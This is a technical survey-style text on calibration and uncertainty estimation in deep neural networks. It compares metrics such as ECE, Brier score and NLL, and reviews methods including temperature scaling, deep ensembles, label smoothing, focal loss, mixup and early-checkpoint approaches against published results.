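# Training protocols for calibration, uncertainty estimation and extrapolation in deep neural networks

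## Calibration, uncertainty and extrapolation: what they mean and how they are measured

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives each answer a probability of being right, called its confidence. Confidence matters when someone must decide whether to act on the answer or pass the case to a person, such as a doctor who could review a medical scan. Deep networks are very accurate on many classification tasks, but their confidence is often unreliable. Many assign 95% confidence to answers that are right far less often than that, and their confidence can stay just as high on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

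Engineers can respond by redesigning the network, correcting its probabilities after training, or changing the training protocol, which comprises the data, inputs, targets, loss and schedule. Most protocol changes are architecture-agnostic, meaning they work with many kinds of network after at most a small alteration, such as a wider first layer. Examples include label smoothing, which softens the all-or-nothing targets of ordinary training, and anchored training, which replaces the input with a reference sample and the input minus that reference. Whether a protocol's gains are real depends a good deal on the metric and the baseline used to assess them.

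### How a classifier becomes too confident

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its confidence. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an example whose correct class is $y$ equals $-\log p_y$. At $p_y = 0.9$ the loss is 0.105, at 0.99 it is 0.010, and at 0.999 it is 0.001, but it never reaches zero. So even after a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between the logits. Doubling every logit, for example, widens the gaps and leaves every answer the same.

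In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed this explanation for overconfidence and supported it with a training curve. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional image classifier with skip connections, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping early would have kept the better probabilities but lost two points of accuracy, and most people prefer the accuracy.

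This is a bit odd, because in theory minimizing cross-entropy gives correct probabilities. But as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that guarantee assumes infinite data and a loss at its minimum. A real training set usually contains each image once, with one label, and the loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1.

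### Scoring the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its hit rate. Among all answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

Nobody can check this at every value of $p$ with a finite test set. The usual workaround sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

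$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10%.

ECE is easy to interpret, but a model can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. With ten classes of equal size, a model that ignores its input and assigns probability 0.1 to every class has an ECE of exactly zero, because its confidence is always 0.1 and whichever class it picks is right one time in ten. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use a constant prediction of this sort in *CalArena* to argue that calibration error alone cannot rank methods.

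The number of bins affects ECE in a subtler way. With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier, and because the formula takes absolute values, that noise raises the measured ECE. The effect is larger for less accurate models. When Minderer and colleagues compared a family of ResNets on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Small ECE differences between papers that bin differently therefore mean very little.

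Proper scoring rules avoid both problems. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected value by reporting the true probability. The two in common use are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), here for one prediction, with $t_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(t_k - p_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{NLL} = -\log p_y$$

Lower is better for both the NLL and the Brier score. The NLL is the same as the cross-entropy loss. Many papers drop the $1/K$ from the Brier score, so Brier scores from different papers can differ by a factor of $K$. An event with a true probability of 0.7 illustrates propriety: a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61, and one who reports 0.9 has 0.76.

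A more useful model assigns 0.9 to its predicted class, spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine classes, and is right 90% of the time. Like the constant model, it has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is about 0.02 rather than 0.09, and its NLL is about 0.54 rather than 2.30. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to the NLL because the NLL has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can dominate the average.

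A proper score mixes calibration with refinement, the model's ability to tell the classes apart, so a better Brier score may come only from a more accurate model. For methods that only rescale the outputs of a finished network, Berta and colleagues note that rescaling cannot improve refinement, so any improvement in the score has to come from calibration. This argument does not apply to training protocols, because they change the network itself. A protocol that raises accuracy will usually improve the Brier score even if it does nothing for calibration, so judging it requires accuracy, ECE and a proper score together.

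### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's confidence can be low for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so more examples of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data and would shrink with more examples. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a patient who consults several doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor finds the case too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic if each is sure but their diagnoses conflict. Averaging their opinions gives the same flat distribution in both cases, although the patient should probably react differently to each.

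The border between the two depends on the model. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and floor area often sell within the month while others don't, which looks like pure noise until location is added as an input. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

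### Familiar, shifted and out-of-support inputs

Epistemic uncertainty should grow as inputs become less familiar. A model might, for example, predict a car's braking distance from its speed after training on speeds between 20 and 100 km/h, most of them near 50. More city traffic of the same kind is in-distribution, meaning that the new inputs follow the training distribution. On a road where everyone drives at 90 to 100 km/h, the inputs have shifted to speeds that are rare in the training data but still within its support, the region where the training distribution has some probability. At 160 km/h the input is out of support, and the model has to extrapolate. Reweighting the training data can't help because the data include no such speeds, so the prediction depends entirely on what the architecture and training protocol impose beyond the last data point. A model with a built-in rule that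 braking distance grows with the square of speed could do well at 160 km/h, while one that extrapolates linearly would predict a dangerously short distance.

Unfamiliar inputs also expose shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training data by relying on a cue that fails elsewhere. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can separate the two by the colour of the ground. A network that does so will label a cow on a beach a camel, possibly with high confidence. Held-out photographs from the same collection share the cue, so test accuracy and ECE measured on them do not reveal the shortcut.

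Researchers cannot identify the exact boundary of the support of the training data for images, so they build test sets with graded damage. The best known, ImageNet-C, applies 19 corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test images at five severities each, which makes 95 altered test sets (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the smaller CIFAR images. Researchers can then plot calibration against the strength of the shift, as *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) does for both CIFAR sets. Two other common test sets use real photographs to cover other kinds of shift. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection made by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains images that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong.

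A harder case is an input that belongs to none of the known classes, such as a house number shown to a network that classifies animals. The task is to flag the input as an anomaly, and the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

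### Temperature scaling

A new protocol has to beat existing methods, and the one that needs the least compute, temperature scaling, requires no retraining. It is a form of post-hoc calibration, the adjustment of a trained model's probabilities using held-out data. It divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. For example, with two classes and logits of 4 and 1, the confidence is 0.95. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2 and 0.5 and the confidence drops to 0.82. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. One chooses the $T$ that minimises NLL on labelled held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

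Guo and colleagues found that fitting this single number cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that it generally matched or beat more elaborate corrections on their image datasets. A training protocol that improves ECE over an untreated network therefore shows little unless it also improves on that network after temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling hardly changes how a network ranks inputs by confidence. With two classes it cannot change the ranking at all, and with more classes it can swap some inputs, usually to little effect. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, measured the consequence on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, an image network built on the attention mechanism of language models. Temperature scaling improved its ECE from 4.64% to 2.80%. But when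 the network could decline to answer and had to keep its error rate at 0.5% on the inputs it did answer, it could answer 39.2% of inputs before scaling and 37.4% after. Averaging four forward passes with randomly drawn weights raised the share to 44.9%, but took about four times as much computation to run.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A better ranking requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the two standard ways to get one both rely on disagreement between several predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) introduced Monte Carlo dropout, which gets these predictions from a single network. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random part of the network's units to zero at each step. Engineers usually switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times,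 and take the average as the prediction and the spread as its uncertainty. They justify this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over all plausible settings of the weights.

Training takes no extra computation if the network already uses dropout, but each prediction takes many passes. The spread also tends to be too small, particularly far from the training data, where it matters most. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the dropped-out versions of the network all lie close to one solution in weight space, so their predictions are too similar. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) also reports that its prediction intervals are too narrow in regions without training data.

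Deep ensembles are the blunter approach. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. For regression, where the target is a number, each network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

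$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

Here $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The first sum is the aleatoric term, the noise that the networks predict, and the second is the epistemic term, their disagreement. If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 1, the total variance is 2, and half of it comes from disagreement.

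Gillis and Trappenberg favour the explanation that different random starts produce useful disagreement because each leads training to a separate solution, and these solutions agree near the data and diverge elsewhere. The survey calls deep ensembles the gold standard, but five networks need five times the storage and five times the computation to train and run. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three vision transformers reached 82.19% accuracy on ImageNet against 80.67% for one, a real but modest gain for three full training runs. A variant that needs less storage and computation shares most of the network and repeats only the last layer, though sharing limits how much the members can disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for instance, trains five linear classifiers on the frozen features of geospatial models.

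Ensembles need calibration too, and some of their apparent lead in earlier comparisons shrinks once every competitor has a tuned temperature. The usual procedure averages the members first and then applies one temperature to the result. Heiss and colleagues object that one number cannot fix an ensemble that overstates the noise and understates its own ignorance, and JUCAL, their method, uses two. If $f_m$ is the logit vector of member $m$ and $\bar f$ the average over members, JUCAL replaces $f_m$ with

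$$\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}$$

and then applies the softmax and averages. The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature. The constant $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the disagreement: two members with a logit of 1 and 3 for some class move to 0 and 4 at $c_2 = 2$. Where the members already agree, $c_2$ does almost nothing, so it can raise the uncertainty on strange inputs and leave familiar ones alone. Like a temperature, both constants come from minimising the NLL on held-out data.

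Heiss and colleagues tested this on twelve text-classification datasets with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. On most of them, five networks with JUCAL beat fifty with a single temperature, and took about a tenth of the compute to run. The held-out sets were rather large, and it is unclear how well JUCAL's two constants would fit on a small one. Even so, the result makes it harder for a single-network method to replace ensembles, because it would have to compete with a smaller and better ensemble than before.

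### Are modern networks still overconfident?

Results published by Guo and colleagues in 2017 suggested that better networks would be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a far more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an average confidence well above its accuracy. ECE rose with depth, width, batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Before any correction, ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of their datasets.

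Four years later, Minderer and colleagues found that this interpretation no longer held. They measured 180 image models from 16 families, and some of the most accurate, notably vision transformers and the MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolution nor attention), were also among the best calibrated. More pretraining data did not explain the result. One ResNet had an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images respectively. They suspected that the better calibration came from the architecture.

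In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that newer models were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling corrected most of the underconfidence, as it had corrected overconfidence in 2017.

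| Network and data | Source | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Many training protocols work by lowering the network's confidence, which makes calibration worse if the network is already underconfident. A gain on a 2016 ResNet may therefore not carry over to a recent model, or may reverse.

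Temperature scaling is no longer the best correction either. Berta and colleagues ran dozens of post-hoc methods through nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score. Methods that sort predictions into bins looked good on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Smooth corrections did better. For problems with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It mixes the logits of different classes under a carefully chosen penalty. Two other flexible methods without that penalty barely improved on temperature scaling. Structured matrix scaling comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an outside replication would be welcome. On two-class problems with older tabular models, no correction consistently beat the original probabilities. The benchmark has no language models, and each experiment draws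 its calibration and test predictions from the same dataset.

Such corrections are much less effective under distribution shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Calibration deteriorated along with accuracy, and methods that helped on familiar data did not necessarily help on shifted data. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling could even make calibration worse. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, it raised the ECE of EVA, a recent transformer, by 0.018 and 0.034 over the untreated network. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, and EVA's initial underconfidence had partly offset this effect. A temperature fitted on clean images removes that underconfidence.

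The untreated new models held up well on ImageNet, where their ECE fell as the corruption of the images grew. But when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and another recent model on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error, as it had in older networks. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not from the architecture. Minderer and colleagues had suspected roughly the reverse. They had varied the amount of pretraining data and the length of pretraining separately for one family of ResNets, and found that the amount of data made no significant difference to calibration on ordinary ImageNet images. Hekler and colleagues ran no such controlled comparison on the newer models, so the question is still open.

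## Changing the targets or the loss: label smoothing, focal loss, mixup and early checkpoints

The simplest remedies for overconfidence reduce how strongly cross-entropy pushes the logits toward extreme values, without changing the architecture. Label smoothing and mixup change the target, focal loss changes how much each example counts, and EUA-Cal, a method from October 2026, builds part of the target from an earlier version of the same network. Each has lowered ECE in at least some published comparisons. It is less clear whether they achieve anything that temperature scaling after ordinary training would not.

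### Softer targets and weaker gradients

Label smoothing takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the target away from the correct class $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three classes and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, in which the hard label (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The cross-entropy against this smoothed label is lowest when the network outputs the same probabilities. It is 0.39 when the correct class gets 0.90, but 0.54 at 0.99 and 0.76 at 0.999. The gradient for the correct class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target, $p_y - t_y$, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. At $p_y = 0.95$ the hard label gives a gradient of −0.05, so the logit rises, while the smoothed label gives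 +0.05, so the logit falls.

Focal loss keeps the hard label and multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as $p_y$ grows:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Focal loss was designed for object detection with very unequal class sizes, and its effect on calibration was a by-product. With $\gamma = 2$, the upward push on the correct logit is 0.30 at $p_y = 0.5$, compared with 0.50 under cross-entropy, and 0.003 at $p_y = 0.9$, compared with 0.10. Focal loss never pushes the correct logit down, but it almost stops pushing it up once an example is easy. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Socrates Loss* that easy examples would otherwise keep inflating the logits.

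Mixup blends two training examples, labels included:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a photograph of a cat with one of a dog by giving each cat pixel a weight of 0.7 and the corresponding dog pixel a weight of 0.3. The target is likewise 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. During training, new values of $\lambda$ are drawn from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. A small $\alpha$ gives values close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates most blends, while $\alpha = 1$ makes every ratio equally likely.

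Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup improved calibration on image and text datasets. ECE was lowest with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and larger values could make the network underconfident. When they blended only the images and gave each blend the hard label of its nearer class, they saw no comparable gain in calibration, so the benefit comes from the soft labels and not from the extra variety of images.

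Mixup's blended labels amount, on average, to label smoothing. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier result that mixup shrinks every input and label towards the dataset average, then adds zero-mean noise. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, and with each blend counted as a copy of its larger ingredient, the average target is 0.775 for the correct class and 0.025 for each of the others, the same as label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

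Label smoothing and focal loss both lower confidence by introducing a bias. Neither is a proper scoring rule, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) note in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, so even with unlimited data the network would not learn the true probabilities. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.68 for label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at about 0.58 for focal loss with $\gamma = 2$. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the two may differ in size.

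### An early checkpoint as part of the target

Label smoothing softens the target by the same amount for a sharp photograph of a truck and a blurred one that might be a ship. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie and colleagues propose EUA-Cal (early uncertainty anchored calibration), which varies the softening by example. The method is based on their observation that ECE tends to reach its minimum early in training and then rise, while accuracy improves only a little. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open-weight language model, on the science questions of the SciQ dataset, accuracy rose from 93.00% at an early step to 93.40% at a late one, while ECE rose from 2.82% to 6.33%.

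EUA-Cal trains with ordinary cross-entropy up to an epoch chosen on validation data, then freezes a copy of the network. For each training example, the frozen copy computes class probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ and a feature vector, which is the input to the last layer. EUA-Cal averages the feature vectors within each class to get a prototype, giving more weight to examples whose true label has a high probability under $p^{\text{early}}$. A softmax over the cosine similarities between an example's features and the prototypes gives a second set of class probabilities, $q$. For an image whose features lie halfway between the cat and dog prototypes, $q$ is split between cat and dog.

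The training loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + a\,D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + b\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ is the current prediction, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The weights $a$ and $b$ lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Since $p^{\text{early}}$ and $q$ stay fixed, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising plain cross-entropy against a blended target:

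$$t = \frac{y + a\,p^{\text{early}} + b\,q}{1+a+b}$$

If $a = b = 0.2$ and both $p^{\text{early}}$ and $q$ give the true class a probability of 0.98, its target is 0.994, which is hardly softened. If both give it 0.50, the target is 0.857. Label smoothing with ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ would set the target to 0.955 in both cases. The probability removed from the true class also goes mostly to the classes that the image resembles, whereas label smoothing spreads it evenly.

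Xie and colleagues tested EUA-Cal on eight models. Five are image networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) and the other three are language models of about eight billion parameters, fine-tuned with small adapter weights to answer multiple-choice questions. There were six training datasets, three of images and three of questions, and most results average three runs. With ResNet-50, the ECE and accuracy in percent were:

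| Training method | CIFAR-10: ECE / accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE / accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.36 / 94.57 | 9.19 / 76.75 | 5.54 / 64.45 |
| Label smoothing | 3.74 / 94.78 | 3.96 / 76.77 | 3.78 / 63.58 |
| Focal loss | 1.81 / 94.40 | 1.77 / 75.88 | 1.57 / 62.94 |
| Mixup | 1.74 / 95.01 | 5.40 / 77.78 | 3.30 / 63.58 |
| EUA-Cal | 0.54 / 94.63 | 1.28 / 77.66 | 1.38 / 65.31 |

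Label smoothing made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that most CIFAR-10 images are easy. The model is right about 99% of the time on these images, but label smoothing keeps its confidence near the target of 0.955, which leaves a gap of three or four points on most of the test set. Focal loss did much better on all three datasets but lost some accuracy each time. EUA-Cal had the lowest ECE throughout and matched or improved on the accuracy of cross-entropy. Its lead was narrow on CIFAR-100, where CSAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, reached an ECE of 1.40% with higher accuracy (78.82%). The comparison is also a little uneven, because label smoothing, focal loss and mixup each ran at one fixed strength, while EUA-Cal's weights were chosen from a range and its early epoch was chosen using validation data.

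The gains were larger on language models. Llama3-8B fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, had an ECE of 17.24% with cross-entropy and 3.60% with EUA-Cal, while accuracy fell from 81.31% to 80.94%. The frozen copy is sometimes the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so much of the benefit may come from preserving the pretrained model's calibration. On the easier ARC questions, label smoothing had a lower ECE than EUA-Cal with Llama3.1-8B (3.01% against 3.38%).

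Some of the improvement in calibration carried over to different test data. After fine-tuning on the easy questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 18.25% on the hard ones with cross-entropy and 9.25% with EUA-Cal, though accuracy fell by about two points. Anomaly detection improved only slightly, even though ECE on CIFAR-10 fell sixfold. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 87.41% to 89.16%, and the average gain over four such pairs was 1.31 points.

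The choice of checkpoint matters a good deal. When Xie and colleagues froze a late model with better validation accuracy, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.24%, which is better than cross-entropy alone but far worse than the 1.28% from the early checkpoint. The best epoch was 60 on CIFAR and 40 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is when their schedule first cuts the learning rate on each dataset. The schedule may therefore partly explain the early minimum, and anyone using a different schedule would have to search for the best epoch again.

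That search needs labelled validation data, as does temperature scaling, so EUA-Cal lacks the usual advantage of calibrating during training, which is not needing a held-out set. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* compares EUA-Cal with twelve other methods on ResNet-50 but leaves out cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, which would use the same validation data and almost no computation. For a rough comparison, the ResNet-50 networks that Wang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy had ECEs of 0.79% on CIFAR-10, 2.41% on CIFAR-100 and 1.23% on Tiny-ImageNet after temperature scaling. The training recipes differ, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that EUA-Cal is better on CIFAR-100 and about level on the other two datasets, a much smaller lead than the table above suggests.

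### What remains after temperature scaling

A fairer test gives every method a tuned temperature. Horowitz and Gal did this for cross-entropy and seven training methods, including their own, on image, text and tabular data. They tuned every method for the lowest NLL on validation data. On the CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling shrank the spread in ECE between methods from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1. Fitting a single temperature after training could therefore provide most of the ECE improvement that the confidence-lowering methods had achieved.

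The NLL shows whether the probabilities also became more informative. Their own method, NeSCal, keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty when a training example and its ten nearest neighbours in feature space get different predictions. The NLL before and after temperature scaling (lower is better) was:

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
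| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.184 → 0.170 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.776 → 0.761 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.250 → 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

This table doesn't support a general verdict on label smoothing or focal loss. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing does better than cross-entropy before scaling, but after scaling it does worse in all four CIFAR settings. On the text data, it keeps a large advantage after scaling. Focal loss keeps a real advantage with the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 but almost none with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and it does considerably worse than cross-entropy on the Covertype data.

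After temperature scaling, NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven settings, and the lowest of all methods in seven of the eight image and tabular ones. Horowitz and Gal argue that its gains survive scaling because the two methods correct different errors. Averaging the predictions of neighbours can remove errors that differ between them, but not an error they share, such as general overconfidence, which temperature scaling removes. The gains on text and tabular data were only about 1% or less. NeSCal was also more accurate than cross-entropy in nine of the eleven settings, so part of the improvement in NLL is due to better classification rather than better calibration.

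Mixup does badly on the same test. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on four image datasets, using four ResNets of different depths and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% afterwards. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 2.22% to 1.07% with mixup and from 3.99% to 0.79% with ordinary training. Most of the exceptions were on CIFAR-100, and the two deepest networks had fewer of them. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can give worse calibration than ordinary training once both have a tuned temperature.

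A better-calibrated network can be harder to correct with temperature scaling, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and classified with 99% accuracy, and the other half are hard and classified with 80% accuracy. An ordinary two-class network gives them confidences of 0.9999 and 0.94. Both are too high, and dividing the logits by 2 corrects them to 0.99 and 0.80. A network trained with soft labels gives confidences of 0.93 and 0.88. Its ECE is slightly lower before scaling (7.0% against 7.6%), but its confidence is too low on the easy inputs and too high on the hard ones. Changing the temperature raises both confidences or lowers both, and no temperature brings the ECE below 6%.

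Wang and colleagues tested four stripped-down versions of mixup to find out which part causes the harm. The two with softened labels had much larger errors after temperature scaling than the two with hard labels. Of the hard-label versions, one blended images only within a class and the other kept one image's label for the whole blend, but both lost mixup's accuracy gain. Their fix blends each pair of images twice, in different proportions. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the logits for blends of 80/20 and 20/80, and the network behaves roughly linearly between the two images, then $(f_1 - 0.25 f_2)/0.75$ recovers the logits of the first image, so training can use that image's original hard label. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Xie and colleagues, this method had a higher ECE than EUA-Cal but was about a point more accurate on both CIFAR datasets.

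Soft labels also combine poorly with ensembles. Averaging several networks already lowers confidence, and *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that adding mixup made calibration worse for three kinds of ensemble. Applying mixup only to classes where the model was overconfident solved the problem.

There is still a case for calibrating during training. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling gets worse as classes overlap more, and with many classes it can end up no better than random. Roughly, a network that has fitted every training label can be as confident where classes overlap as where they don't, and a single temperature can't adjust the two regions differently. A modified mixup loss does reach reasonable calibration in their setting. Their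 experiments created overlap by adding label noise to standard image datasets, and mixup clearly beat ordinary training there. Wang and colleagues used the datasets' original labels, so the two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the case for mixup is stronger when labels are noisier.

### Keeping early calibration or restoring it later

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, draws a different conclusion from the observation behind EUA-Cal. It splits the validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well a model separates the classes. The two errors reach their minimum at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss is a compromise that minimizes neither. In their example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement error kept falling after calibration error had started to rise.

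They ignore calibration during training because it is easy to repair afterwards, while refinement isn't. After every epoch they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the validation loss with that temperature applied. They keep the epoch where this corrected loss is lowest, along with its temperature. For the ResNet-18, this epoch comes later than the one ordinary early stopping would choose, and has a higher raw loss but a lower corrected loss. Across two networks and three image datasets, with ten runs each, this method gave a lower test loss than stopping on the raw validation loss and then fitting a temperature. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but results on small ones were noisy.

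Xie and colleagues preserve the early model's calibration, while Berta and colleagues let calibration worsen during training and restore it at the end. The second approach takes less compute and needs no changes to the loss. EUA-Cal could still be better if its per-example targets carry information that a single temperature can't restore, and its modest AUROC gains are slight evidence that they do. To decide between the two approaches, we would need to compare their NLL after temperature scaling on the same data splits.

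### Choosing which answers to decline

When a network can pass its doubtful cases to a person, how it ranks its answers by confidence matters most, and ECE measures little of that. As Gharoun and colleagues point out, a group of predictions can have the right average confidence even if the network is just as confident in the wrong answers as in the correct ones.

Label smoothing damages this ranking. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when every prediction counted. As the least confident predictions were rejected, ordinary cross-entropy soon gave a lower error rate, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With an allowed error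 rate of 1% on ImageNet, almost all of the smoothed networks' predictions had to be rejected.

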